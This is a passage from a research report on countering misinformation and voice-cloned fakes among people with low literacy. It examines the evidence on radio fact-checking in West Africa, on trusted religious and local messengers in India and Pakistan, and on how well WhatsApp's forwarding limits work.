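This is close to the approach that did best in Freetown, and it suits people who can't read because they can ask the question and hear the answer. However, the evidence that it changes beliefs comes only from listeners' own accounts. One listener, Mariama Ibrahim, told Dubawa that she felt relieved after the COVID-19 broadcast and no longer easily believes every message she receives. She may have become better at judging messages, or only more suspicious of them. The station's reach is also unclear. The article gives about 800 communities and over 2,000 households, which would be fewer than three households per community.

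A radio station may also need hours or days to verify a claim that can spread through a community within a minute. For an urgent message, calling a relative back or using a tipline that answers with a voice note would be quicker. Radio is better suited to rumours that last for weeks, such as the ones about typhoid and sterility.

Africa Check has used drama to hold radio audiences. *互動+教育+娛樂 南非查核組織Africa Check用「廣播劇」打擊疫苗錯誤資訊*, a report by 何 and 陳 for a Taiwanese fact-checking site, describes two series about vaccines, one in Pidgin on a Nigerian station and one in Wolof in Senegal. Listeners could phone in and act a part. The stations had about 1 million and 610,000 listeners overall, but these figures don't show how many heard the dramas. Africa Check's *Learning from radio's unique and resilient power to reach communities* presents the organisation's local-language dramas as proof that radio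 can bring facts to people who are offline. The dramas may well do that, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether listeners believed the facts.

Other projects have the same gap. Faso Check broadcasts short audio fact-checks in four languages on partner stations in Burkina Faso, sometimes about claims that communities bring to it, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Francophone media normalise fact-checking with creativity*. In Malawi, researchers ran a national health talk show and concluded that it had dispelled misconceptions, based on discussions with established listening clubs and text messages from the public, according to *Public engagement in Malawi through a health-talk radio programme 'Umoyo nkukambirana'*. Men sent 64% of the texts, and people who can't write presumably sent few or none, so a station would have to take calls to hear from them.

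Radio stations can gain some of the trust people place in health workers by putting them on air. *Disseminating reliable health information through participatory radio programming on Indigenous language media* (2024), an interview study of three rural Ghanaian stations, recommends doing so. It also identifies commercial media, herbalists and religious leaders as important sources of health falsehoods, and stations interview some of these people or sell them airtime.

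### Listeners, money and officials

Radio can reach many people without changing what they believe. In the parts of Burkina Faso without the campaign, 63% of women had heard about family planning on the radio in the past month, but a quarter still believed that contraceptives cause sterility. Stations there carried about 31 hours a year on the subject, much of it announcing when clinics would offer free contraceptives. Women could listen to all of it without hearing anyone say that the sterility rumour was wrong. The campaign broadcast 195 hours a year and addressed women's fears.

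Few stations could afford that much airtime or the research behind it. Dubawa reports that Simli Radio is short of money and staff. In Benin, a fact-checking scheme broadcast by partner radio stations ended in 2023 when the money ran out, although one station carried on by itself. The effects in Ghana had more than halved within a month, so a station probably has to repeat its corrections. A project that closes after two years leaves listeners without corrections for later rumours.

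Stations also need the government's permission to broadcast. The founders of Mobile Vaani, a voice service in rural central India, had worked with community radio but chose phones instead in 2012. According to *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019), licences were slow to obtain and the law limited a community station's signal to 10 to 15 kilometres. Callers listen and speak through recorded menus, so the service suits people who can't read, but it doesn't reach those without a phone. In Ghana, the government has drafted a law against deliberate misinformation, which Dubawa says civil society groups are now examining. A station that repeats a rumour to refute it would want to be sure that the law doesn't treat this as deliberate misinformation.

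A station's dependence on officials also limits what it can check. It can reasonably ask the health service about an outbreak, but asking a district chief whether a leaked recording of him taking a bribe is real would settle nothing, because he would call it fake either way. This is the liar's dividend at village level. A small station can't easily challenge the denial if its licence or electricity supply depends on the people in the recording. It could look for others who were present, or send the recording to fact-checkers in the capital with better tools, and meanwhile tell listeners that it doesn't know whether the recording is real.

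### When the fake is a voice

Radio can spread a fake as well as correct one. Sudan's national television has broadcast an AI-made recording of a general as genuine, and radio listeners have even fewer clues because they cannot see the speaker's lips. Radio accounted for only 1.5% of the false publications that fact-checkers recorded during Ghana's 2024 election, or about two items. But the real share could be a good deal higher, because searching social media is much easier than listening to hundreds of local stations in a dozen languages.

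A station's best protection is to ask the person concerned before playing anything, as Simli's journalists already do. This is easier when that person is a district health officer than when it is a president. If a caller plays a voice note live on air, there is no time to ask anyone, so the presenter should stop it and offer to check it off air.

A station correcting a voice clone of a minister has to decide whether to play it. This question did not arise in the rumour trials in Freetown and Burkina Faso, where actors voiced the false beliefs and nobody could mistake them for a minister. Playing the clone lets people hear exactly what to watch out for, but anyone who tunes in halfway hears what sounds like the minister making the false claim. It would be safer for the presenter to describe the message in her own words, say at once that it is fake, and then report what the minister actually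 told the station. People who have already received the voice note would still recognise it from her description.

Fraudsters also have reason to clone radio presenters' voices. Thousands of people who read little may know a presenter's voice better than any official's, and she has recorded hours of speech that a fraudster can copy. The station can warn listeners that she will never ask for money or send health advice by voice note, and that it will broadcast anything important on its own frequency at the usual time. A fraudster who can fill a WhatsApp group with cloned voice notes would still find it hard to take over that broadcast.

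## Do corrections work better from trusted local people?

People say they would pass on a correction from a close friend more readily than one from an acquaintance, and men in Pakistani villages changed their behaviour when imams backed a health campaign. There is much less evidence that people believe a correction more because of who delivers it. The most useful trials took place in Indian slums and Pakistani villages, where people listened to the messages and many probably struggled to read. Those trials were about COVID-19, and none of the experiments on messengers asked people to judge synthetic media.

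### Checking the person instead of the clip

A woman who can't read can't check for herself whether a minister really recorded the voice note on her phone, but she may know from experience whether the nurse who calls it a fake is careful and honest. She often has little other evidence. *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), by Irene Pasquetto and colleagues, examined about 50 doubtful messages that WhatsApp users in India and Nigeria had received and sent to the researchers. Only a third of the messages linked to a website, a news outlet or a social media page.

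Asking someone can prevent losses. Ahluwalia's *Rural Fact-Checkers for Community* quotes a man whose callers told him he had won 2.5 million rupees in a lottery. He was ready to pay their fee, but when they asked for a larger deposit, he consulted the person who runs an information service in his community and realised it was a fraud.

Badrinathan told Rediff that "if the messenger is trusted, people are far more open to the message", citing parents' trust in the agency behind the Bihar course. But getting people to attend a course is different from getting them to give up a false belief. Testing whether trusted messengers make corrections work better requires giving everyone the same correction and varying only the messenger.

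### Friends and strangers in a chat

Pasquetto and colleagues came close to testing this with about 5,700 mobile internet users in India, Pakistan and Nigeria. Each participant gave the first name of a close friend or relative, or of a casual acquaintance, who either shared or opposed their political views. They then saw a false claim that suited their own party, followed by a correction, and were asked to imagine that the person they had named had sent the correction.

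In Pasquetto and colleagues' study, participants were more willing to pass on a correction if it came from someone close to them, and more willing still if that person also shared their politics. Closeness helped only when participants believed the correction. In the randomised comparison, the effect of closeness appeared only among the people who passed the attention checks, about half of the total. The researchers call corrections from credible people more effective in general, but their results on senders cover only willingness to pass a correction on.

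The format of the correction did affect belief. In India and Pakistan, a voice message lowered belief in the false claim more than a text or an image did. The researchers couldn't test this in Nigeria. Most participants lived in cities, and about four-fifths of the Indians and Nigerians had a qualification beyond secondary school, so difficulty with reading can't explain why they preferred to listen. People who can't read have an even stronger reason to prefer audio. The South African podcasts that did no better than texts lasted several minutes, whereas a voice note can be much shorter.

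People also change their minds when a stranger objects. In an online experiment with about 5,100 Indians, corrections by other members of a chat substantially reduced belief in false claims (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2024, *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*). The participants were Hindi speakers recruited through Facebook, who read screenshots of chats in which strangers had posted the claims (Chowdhury, 2020, *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*), so personal trust can't have played much part. ThePrint reports that a bare "I don't think that's true, bro" worked about as well as a correction that cited fact-checkers.

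A similar test on Facebook posts found a smaller effect. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 1,000 Indians false posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment from another user underneath. The comment lowered belief by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3, which could be due to chance. A comment with a link to a news organisation's fact-check lowered it by 0.16. Across India, Brazil and Britain together, the researchers couldn't show that adding the link made a difference.

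They also cite an experiment in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. A meta-analysis they mention found that experts' corrections work better, but it compared experts in some studies with ordinary users in others, and those studies may have differed in other ways.

All these participants could read and weigh the content of a correction. People who can't follow the evidence may rely more on who delivers it, but no experiment here shows this. Friends probably help most by sharing corrections where fact-checkers can't reach, such as encrypted chats, where a correction spreads only if someone forwards it.

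### A greeting from one's own religion

In *Religious proximity and misinformation*, Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of shared religion among people more likely to have trouble reading. Between October 2020 and January 2021, they phoned a random sample of slum residents in Lucknow and Kanpur, in Uttar Pradesh, where literacy in slums averages about 78%, and played them two recorded messages of about a minute and a half. The researchers had also prepared WhatsApp videos to send to anyone who replied to an opening "Hi", but they got replies from only 2.5% of the phone numbers.

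A local resident introduced each call with either "namaste", which signals a Hindu speaker, or "salam alaykum", which signals a Muslim one. Doctors from well-known local hospitals then explained how to avoid COVID-19. They also said that a vegetarian diet doesn't protect against the disease and, in the second call, that Indians have no special immunity. The doctors gave no sign of their own religion. A comparison group heard the same greetings followed by gossip about film stars.

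Two weeks after each call, interviewers asked people about their precautions and beliefs. They also read out false statements, such as the claim that vegetarians needn't worry about the virus, and attributed each to a person with a Hindu or Muslim name or just to "people". In the table, 0 means strong disagreement and 100 strong agreement. The last column shows the average for a mismatched greeting plus the estimated effect of a matching one.

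| | Film gossip | Doctors, greeting from another religion | Doctors, greeting from own religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes a vegetarian diet protects | 56.3 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Agrees with a falsehood from someone of own religion | 48.5 | 49.8 | 47.2 |
| Agrees with a falsehood from anyone else | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Precautions taken, in standard deviations | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The matching greeting had its clearest effect on reported behaviour, where doctors with a mismatched greeting did no better than the gossip. Beliefs changed much less. The drop in belief about vegetarian diets could be due to chance, and belief in Indians' immunity didn't change. People agreed two to three points less with falsehoods from their own religious group after a matching greeting than after a mismatched one, but about half of that gap arose because the mismatched doctors did slightly worse than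 the gossip.

Armand and colleagues suggest that people heeded the matching message more, listened for longer, or both. Those who answered listened to 45% of the matching message, compared with 40% of the non-matching one, but slightly fewer people answered the matching calls. Averaged over everyone the researchers phoned, the matching greeting added only about a second of listening, which can hardly explain the difference in behaviour.

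The person who gave the greeting was a stranger to most listeners, so the trial tested the effect of a sign of shared religion, not of hearing from a known neighbour. The doctors' message also led people to report checking information less often. Among those who got it, 33% said they always or very often checked, compared with 35% in the gossip group. The researchers think this is because people felt more confident in dismissing falsehoods. Hearing from a trusted source may also have made checking seem unnecessary, which would be a problem if the source were wrong or fake.

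In *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025) tested corrections that appealed to the authority of scripture. They recruited 1,600 Hindus online and showed them screenshots of a WhatsApp chat in which one user posted a false claim and another corrected it. Some corrections only said the claim was wrong. Others added a verse about truth or slander from the Bhagavad Gita or the Mahabharata, and in some versions the chat's name also showed that it belonged to a Hindu group or to BJP supporters.

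Every correction helped against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The verse alone worked best, making people about 16% less vulnerable than those who saw an unrelated chat. Only corrections with a verse also reduced belief in falsehoods that nobody had corrected. For false cures, which draw on older traditions, neither the plain correction nor the verse alone worked. Adding the group's name helped, though not significantly more than the plain correction.

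The effects of the verses didn't vary with how religious people were, although the most devout should have changed their minds most if the verses worked through religious authority. The verses may instead have made the correction more memorable or reminded people that truth matters. Someone could read a verse aloud to people who can't read, but participants in this experiment had to read everything. They were also members of an online panel and better educated than most Indians.

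### Imams, health workers and influential villagers

The strongest evidence that a local figure can change behaviour comes from a trial in 886 villages in Punjab and Sindh, reported in *The Power of Faith* (Avdeenko, Gärtner and colleagues, 2025). Participants had four years of schooling on average, so many probably had low literacy, but the researchers delivered everything by voice. They randomly assigned each village to one of three groups. In the first, staff of a rural charity phoned people for 15 to 20 minutes about COVID-19. In the second, people got the same call and imams also read a short version over mosque loudspeakers. The third group got neither.

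Two months later, the phone call alone had made no measurable difference to behaviour. In the villages with imams, 55% of men had worked outside the home in the past week, compared with 60% in the villages that got nothing. Men there also worked nearly half a day less per week and earned about 11% less, although the announcements hadn't mentioned work. The announcements had asked people to wear masks and wash their hands, but neither practice increased.

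Women in those villages learned more about the disease but didn't change their behaviour, perhaps partly because fewer of them had outside jobs to stay away from. The audio drama in Ghana likewise changed opinions but not intentions. The men, by contrast, knew no more about the virus than men elsewhere, but they were more worried about infecting their families. An imam might similarly persuade people to stop forwarding a voice note without teaching them how to recognise the next fake.

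The trial can't separate the effect of the imams' authority from that of the loudspeaker. Villages with the loudspeaker heard an average of 147 announcements over about three weeks, while people in phone-only villages got one call. Avdeenko and colleagues found no sign that more announcements had more effect, and the effect varied with how religious people were, which suggests that the messenger mattered. A fairer test would have a schoolteacher read the same words over the same loudspeaker. The imams' extra effect is also somewhat uncertain, because a gap in working habits this large would appear by chance about one time in 13 if they added nothing.

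Imams can help only if they agree to. Vyborny (2024), in *Religious Leaders' Compliance with State Authority*, tested one-to-one conversations with religious leaders in Pakistan. Afterwards, the leaders were 25% more likely to tell a visitor that he must wear a mask to attend prayers. *Persuasion and public health* explains that the visitor was a "mystery shopper", so the leaders didn't know about the test. Including religious content in the conversations made no difference, but they worked mainly on leaders who already understood how COVID-19 spreads. A leader who doesn't know that software can copy a voice would probably need a demonstration first.

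The most trusted messenger varies by place. In the Uttar Pradesh slums, people rated their trust in COVID-19 information from doctors at 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for religious leaders. In Pakistan, 97% of people trust religious institutions, but only 39% have some confidence in the World Health Organization.

The Mittal South Asia Institute (2026) describes a trial that would directly compare imams and health workers as messengers. Adil Ahsan planned to launch it with hundreds of them in Punjab, Pakistan, in summer 2026. The trial would randomly assign thousands of couples to hear health information from their imam, their health worker or nobody. Ahsan had already learned that both groups talk mainly to the men when they address couples in a group, because men and women sit apart. A programme that relies on public meetings could therefore miss many of the women who can't read.

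Programmes in Pakistan already use both trusted local people and empathetic listening. Saeed (2024) describes religious scholars who back vaccination near Peshawar, in an area that health workers knew for refusing it. Gavi's *In Pakistan, repairing the damage done by false vaccine rumours is slow* reports that staff who visited hesitant families said training in listening with empathy had helped them build trust. That fits the South African trial, in which an empathetic podcast did better than a plain one. But the Pakistani accounts come from people involved in the programmes, and neither compares families who got such visits with families who didn't.

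A programme could also ask villagers which of their neighbours are good at spreading news, and recruit those people. Avdeenko and colleagues cite trials by Banerjee and others in which influential local people passed on immunisation reminders. However, people can act on a reminder without giving up a belief, and those who are good at spreading news may not be the most careful judges of whether it is true. Recruits would need a reliable source, such as a health office or a tipline.

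### What the village fact-checkers' figures show

The Rural Fact-Checkers programme, run by the Indian charity Digital Empowerment Foundation, trained 1,000 rural women in six states in 2024 and 2025, including homemakers and community health workers. The women learned to use the internet, handle digital payments, check claims and apply for government benefits. They practised on viral messages and scams, and the charity expects them to teach others in their villages.

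Ahluwalia reports that 82% of the women showed better awareness of misinformation and fact-checking after the training, compared with 59% before. But in the earlier survey, 59 of 91 women checked facts, which is 65%. In the conclusion, Ahluwalia describes the rise from 59% to 82% as a rise in the use of several sources before sharing, but the figure for that in the results section is 73%.

A bigger concern is that the two surveys may well have reached different women. The share who owned a digital device rose from 30% to 75% between the surveys, though the training doesn't seem to have included handing out phones. If the women did differ, some of the other gains could also reflect who answered. The study also had no comparison group.

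Even perfect figures of this kind would describe only the trained women. The charity wants their neighbours to believe fewer falsehoods, and to measure that it would have to survey the neighbours. It could choose by lottery which villages get a trained checker first, then play people in all the villages the same mixture of genuine and faked voice notes. The survey would also need to record who can read, because checkers may most help people who can't look things up themselves.

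Many of these women also had little freedom to act as checkers. Only 34% in the first survey had full control over their own use of digital devices. A young wife who needs permission to use a phone would find it hard to tell her father-in-law that his message is false. The local charities that Ahluwalia consulted recommended working with teachers, childcare workers, health workers and village council leaders, who can speak up more easily because of their position. The charities also wanted regular meetings to discuss new rumours, because they considered one-off workshops too short to change habits.

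### When the trusted person is the problem

Trusted people also spread falsehoods. Chauchard and Badrinathan report that in March 2020 a Hindu religious group, with the support of a member of parliament, held an event for 200 people to promote cow urine as a cure for COVID-19. Avdeenko and colleagues cite research on northern Nigeria, where religious leaders spread conspiracy theories that led to a boycott of polio vaccination. If an imam can change men's behavior without adding to their knowledge, he can also do so when he is mistaken.

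One safeguard is for leaders to endorse a check that somebody else has made. An imam could announce that the district health office has denied a rumour and name a nurse whom people can ask. The correction would benefit from his standing, he wouldn't have to judge the recording himself, and listeners could discover a mistake by asking the nurse. The trials haven't tested this arrangement, but the Uttar Pradesh calls were similar, with a local resident introducing the message and doctors supplying the facts.

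Seniority makes it harder to correct relatives. Nigerians told Pasquetto and colleagues that it goes against their culture to correct older people or those of higher status. Most of the people they interviewed in India and Nigeria would correct only close friends. Just four corrected others routinely: two journalists, a university librarian and a retired professor. The Bihar pupils, too, were no more willing to correct a friend after their course. Recruiting respected older people makes more sense than asking teenagers to challenge their elders. A grandson who doubts a message could take it to his grandfather's friend, who can raise it without disrespect.

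The Indian chat experiment suggests that a mild expression of doubt may be enough to correct a false message, which makes it less awkward to speak up. Saying "I'm not sure about this one" doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and anyone can record it as a voice note. But the participants only read other people's arguments, and they didn't have to object to an uncle's message in front of the family or face his reply.

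People are most likely to pass on corrections from friends who share their politics, but those friends are also the least likely to notice a falsehood that flatters their side. Political parties use such circles. VoxDev's *How does social media influence democracy?* describes how both main parties in the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu set up local WhatsApp groups and pushed content to members. A local party worker may know everyone in the village but have no interest in correcting a fake that helps the party.

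For political claims, a programme could therefore recruit people from rival groups to announce a correction together. The results from the slums give some support for including each listener's own group, since the doctors' message reduced agreement with that group's falsehoods only when the greeting matched. In a village divided by religion, that means at least one messenger from each side. If the messengers can't agree that a recording is fake, they can still tell listeners that nobody has confirmed it.

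### A trusted voice that anyone can copy

Voice cloning lets fraudsters exploit this kind of trust. Ahluwalia quotes a labourer who lost money because he trusted a message from a known number and wanted to help. With cloning, such a message can also come in a familiar voice. In the Uttar Pradesh trial, a single word of greeting changed how long people listened, and a fraudster can copy a greeting without any software.

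Someone could also fake a correction, for example by cloning a health worker's voice to say that a genuine warning about contaminated medicine is false. Programmes have good reason to use voice messages, which changed beliefs more than text or pictures did in India and Pakistan and suit people who can't read. But fraudsters can exploit the trust people have learned to place in these messages. None of the messenger experiments measured how people respond when the trusted voice itself may be fake.

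Local messengers have an advantage over ministers and celebrities because people can ask them in person whether a message is real. A villager who gets a surprising voice note that seems to come from the imam can ask him about it at prayers, and a health worker can confirm a warning on her next visit. Programmes could teach people to check surprising voice notes this way, and the messengers could say at public meetings that they expect the question. This takes little effort where everyone lives close together, but it doesn't help when the voice sounds like a daughter working abroad.

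## What have forwarding limits achieved?

Forwarding limits can keep some fakes from reaching people, so that no one has to check whether they are real. WhatsApp reports that people have forwarded fewer messages since it introduced limits. Simulations suggest that limits slow a message's spread but don't stop it. None of this research measured whether limits reduce belief in false claims, and none of it looked separately at synthetic media or at people who can't read.

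### From 256 chats to one

Before July 2018, people could forward a WhatsApp message to as many as 256 others at once, with no label showing it was a forward, according to MIT Technology Review. Poynter (2018), a US journalism institute, reported that by then rumours in India had contributed to about a dozen deaths in mob violence since May. WhatsApp cut the limit to 20 chats worldwide and to five in India, where people forward more than in any other country. In India it also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures, videos and audio.

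Six months later, WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to everyone, according to an update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020, early in the pandemic, WhatsApp announced that a message that had already passed through many chats could be forwarded to only one chat at a time. Sources disagree about the 2022 change. The Star's *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022) describes a one-group limit on messages marked "forwarded many times". But The Star's source was WABetaInfo, a site that tracks test versions of the app, and WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* describes the limit as covering any message that has already been forwarded.

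WhatsApp can enforce these rules without reading anyone's messages. Each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one whenever someone forwards it, as WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains. The counter doesn't record who sent the message or who made it.

Groups have grown over the same period. The table shows the largest audience one forward could reach if every chat were a full group.

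| From | Most chats at once | Largest group | Largest audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018 | 20 (5 in India) | 256 | 5,120 (1,280 in India) |
| January 2019 | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| April 2020 | 1, for messages forwarded many times | 256 | 256 |
| Spring 2022 | 1 group, for any forwarded message | 256 | 256 |
| November 2026 | The same | 1,500 | 1,500 |

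The last row uses WhatsApp's new maximum group size of 1,500 members (Moon, *WhatsApp's group chats can now have up to 1,500 members*, 2026). WhatsApp is raising the limit from 1,024 in phases (Free Press Journal, *WhatsApp Group Chat Limit Increased From 1,024 To 1,500 Members*, 2026). Someone who forwards a message to one full group can now reach more people than someone who forwarded it to five full groups in 2019. Most groups are far smaller than the maximum, but the largest ones contribute most to a message's spread.

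WhatsApp once cited small groups as a safeguard. During Brazil's 2018 election, Daniels, the vice-president in charge of the app, argued in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that a person would have to create over 4,000 groups to reach a million people. With 1,500 members in each, fewer than 700 groups would be enough. Channels, the one-way feeds that WhatsApp launched in 2023, let one account post to an unlimited number of followers, and forwarding limits don't slow those posts.

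WhatsApp is testing a "Restricted Chat" feature that limits how people can handle messages and media in a conversation, according to webindia123's *WhatsApp Restricted Chat rolls out to Beta users on Android and iOS* (2026). El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?* (2026) reports a monthly cap on the number of new chats that some users can start. That cap may do more against fraud than any forwarding limit, because a scammer who sends parents a clone of their daughter's voice has to start a new chat with each family without needing to forward anything.

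### What the company's figures leave out

WhatsApp said in April 2020 that its earlier limits had cut forwarding by 25% worldwide. After the one-chat limit began that month, the number of "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70%, according to *WhatsApp says its forwarding limits have cut the spread of viral messages*.

These are large drops, but the company can't see what is in the messages, so it doesn't know how many of the forwards that stopped were false and how many were jokes or prayers. A fall in forwarding also doesn't show that fewer people came across a given rumour, since it may reach the same village by fewer routes.

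Some of the 70% fall might have happened without the one-chat limit as people calmed down, because WhatsApp introduced it just after what it called a significant increase in forwarding during the first weeks of the pandemic. WhatsApp could have run a better test in 2018, when for six months Indians could forward to five chats and everyone else to 20. Comparing the change in India with the change elsewhere would have shown what the stricter limit added, but the company published only the statement that the limit had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world".

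If someone saves a video to their phone and sends it as a new message, WhatsApp's hidden forwarding counter starts again at zero. The video keeps circulating but no longer counts as highly forwarded, so this evasion makes the limit look more successful.

People in some groups probably get around the limits often. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups about Brazilian politics. Among copies of media that WhatsApp had marked at least once as forwarded many times, 59% had no such mark. Some of these may have been early copies that hadn't yet passed through enough chats to be marked. But the researchers conclude that people can easily get around the limits, and people in political groups have more reason than most to try.

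The strictest limit also applies to few messages. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) found that only about 1% of messages in data from India and Brazil had been forwarded many times. The limit still matters because these messages reach the most people, but a 70% fall within this group leaves most of what people receive unchanged.

### A simulated rumour

Researchers without access to WhatsApp's records can simulate how a message spreads. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model that epidemiologists use for infections. A person is "susceptible" before receiving the message, "exposed" after receiving it, and "infected" once they pass it on.

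The researchers built the network from public groups about politics, which they joined through open invitation links. They joined 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, and collected messages from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. They treated two groups as linked if they had a member in common.

Each simulation starts with one randomly chosen spreader and proceeds in rounds. Three numbers determine what happens:

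- Virality is the chance that a spreader shares the message in a given round.
- Exposition is the chance that someone who has received the message becomes a spreader.
- The forward limit is the largest number of groups to which a spreader can send it.

With virality and exposition both set at 10%, the message reached everyone in the network within about 60 rounds, whether the limit was five, 20 or 256 groups. The lower limits mainly delayed the spread. Melo and colleagues report that limits made it about ten times slower, although in their conclusion they give a delay of up to a hundred times when comparing five groups with 256. The benefit was smaller for very infectious messages, which spread quickly under any limit.

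The finding that forwarding limits delay a message's spread but don't prevent it is partly built into the model. In the basic version nobody ever loses interest, and the simulation runs until everyone is a spreader, so a limit can only slow the spread. Real messages get stale, and 80% of the images in the data lasted no more than two days.

The researchers therefore also ran a version in which the message expires. Under the five-group limit, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the people, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all of them. When messages expire, slowing them down can keep them from reaching some people at all. If a rumour would take ten days to reach a village but people stop sharing it after two, the village never hears it. But the expiry results cover only the five-group limit, so they don't show how many fewer people a message reached than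 under limits of 20 or 256 groups. The study also predates the one-chat limit and didn't test anything as strict.

The researchers converted rounds into minutes using the real gaps between posts of the same image. With the Indian timings, 60% of people had received the message within 200 minutes, even with the five-group limit. The Indian groups contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting, so the message would probably spread more slowly among ordinary users. In Indonesia, it took over two weeks for more than 80% of people to become spreaders.

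Slowing a rumour helps only if somebody uses the extra time. A station like Simli Radio in Ghana may need a day or more to check a rumour. If a forwarding limit means the rumour takes ten days to reach listeners instead of one, the station can reach them first. If the rumour still arrives in three hours, the station can only correct people afterwards.

The simulation has no variable for reading ability, and it covers public groups of political enthusiasts, many of them strangers to one another, which work differently from family groups in a village. But Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2019) that public groups form "a sort of backbone" whose activists pass material on to other groups, including private ones. A villager who never joins a political group can still receive what began there. If he is right, the limits matter most on the phones of activists, who are also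 the people most likely to know how to get around them.

### One rumour, worked by hand

A simple sum shows why the same limit can kill one message and barely hinder another:

new spreaders per spreader = chats allowed × members per chat × chance that a member forwards

The number of spreaders grows each round if each spreader creates, on average, more than one new spreader, and the message dies out if that average is below one. The example uses a group of 104 members, the median size of the groups in a study of villages in Uttar Pradesh.

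| Chance that a member forwards | Five chats allowed | One chat allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 2% | 10.4 | 2.08 |

Suppose 100 people are spreading a dull rumour that one chat member in 200 passes on. With a limit of five chats, they produce 260 new spreaders, who produce 676 more, and the fifth round has nearly 12,000. With a limit of one chat, the rounds shrink from 52 new spreaders to 27 to 14, and the rumour stops after adding about 108.

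Even under the strictest limit, which allows forwarding to only one chat, a message keeps spreading to more groups as long as, on average, more than one member of each group forwards it. A warning about child kidnappers could easily spread this way. In groups of 100, a frightening rumour that one member in 50 forwards still doubles its reach with each round of forwarding.

Group size has as much effect as the limit. In a family group of six, even the frightening rumour produces only 0.12 new spreaders per spreader under the one-chat limit. In a full group of 1,500, the dull rumour produces 7.5, although members of very large groups probably read and forward a smaller share of the messages they receive. Raising the maximum group size could therefore undo much of what the forwarding limits achieved.

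Cutting the forwarding limit from five groups to one reduces forwarding less than fivefold, because many people never use their full allowance and the cut doesn't affect someone who forwards to only one group. Messages also spread less than simple arithmetic predicts, because groups overlap and the same people receive a message repeatedly.

Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. People can keep forwarding a message to one chat after another, which takes only a few extra taps. They can also save a clip and upload it as new, which lets them forward it to five chats again. And the 2020 limit starts only after a message has passed through a chain of chats. In the example, five rounds of growth at 2.6 turn one spreader into about 120 before that limit applies. The 2022 rule closes much of this gap for groups, since it applies from the first time someone passes on a forwarded message.

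AI probably makes forwarding limits easier to evade. People already evade them by resending a video as a new message, which starts its counter at zero. With a voice-cloning tool, one person could make 50 versions of a voice note, each with slightly different words, and send each as an original. Nobody has measured how often this happens on WhatsApp. Otherwise, synthetic media such as deepfakes face the same cap as miscaptioned old clips and other content, because the counter depends only on forwarding.

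### What still travels in Uttar Pradesh

The best evidence on WhatsApp messages in villages dates from after the limits took effect. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, analysed 5.16 million messages from 5,953 groups, collected between October 2023 and June 2024. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh had agreed to share them. Survey teams visited ten randomly chosen villages in each of ten districts and recruited people to match the local mix of age, caste and religion, but not of gender.

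A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 items that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times and classified 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech, 116 as propaganda and 1,149 as harmless. The harmless items included greetings, advertisements, religious messages and news. The published figures don't account for the other 242 items.

The researchers knew when a message appeared in each group they could see, but not who had brought it there. They inferred the likely paths from the timing, assumed they could see about 2% of the groups involved, and estimated the rest. The table's last column is a rough calculation from their averages.

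| Type of message | Groups that each group passed it to | Steps from the first group | Groups reached, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 |
| Harmless, forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 |
| All other messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 |

The researchers estimate that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as ordinary messages, and nearly twice as many as harmless messages that had also been forwarded many times. The second comparison is fairer because the fact-checker looked for harmful content only among messages that had already spread widely.

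The relative figures are much more reliable than the absolute ones. If the researchers could see 1% of the groups instead of 2%, the same calculation gives about 1,570 groups for misinformation, and if they could see 5%, about 310. In each case, misinformation reaches four to five times as many groups as ordinary messages.

If about four of a group's 104 members each forward a message to one other group, it can reach nearly four more groups without anyone exceeding the forwarding limits. But the study has no data from before the limits existed, so it can't show what they achieved. Without them, the same messages might have reached many more groups, or only a few more.

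The findings give some support to limits based on how many times a message has been forwarded. Harmful messages are forwarded more than ordinary ones, so a stricter limit on frequently forwarded messages affects them more. But at least 57% of the frequently forwarded messages were harmless, so a forward count alone can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

People could follow most of the harmful content without reading. Liu and colleagues found that video made up about 87% of the hate speech and propaganda, and that pictures and video together made up about 93% of the misinformation. But the format explained little of the spread. When the researchers controlled for content and forwarding count, being a video added only about 0.04 to the number of groups each group passed a message to, while being misinformation added 0.33. People seem to forward these messages mainly for what they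 claim. The study covered text, pictures and video but not voice notes, so we can't tell from it how far a cloned voice would spread.

Messages first posted by people who hadn't finished high school spread no further than messages from those who had. This gives some reason to doubt that less educated people drive the problem, but the finding covers only who first posted a message in the groups the researchers could see, and the study measured schooling rather than reading ability.

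### A limit needs no reading, but the arrows do

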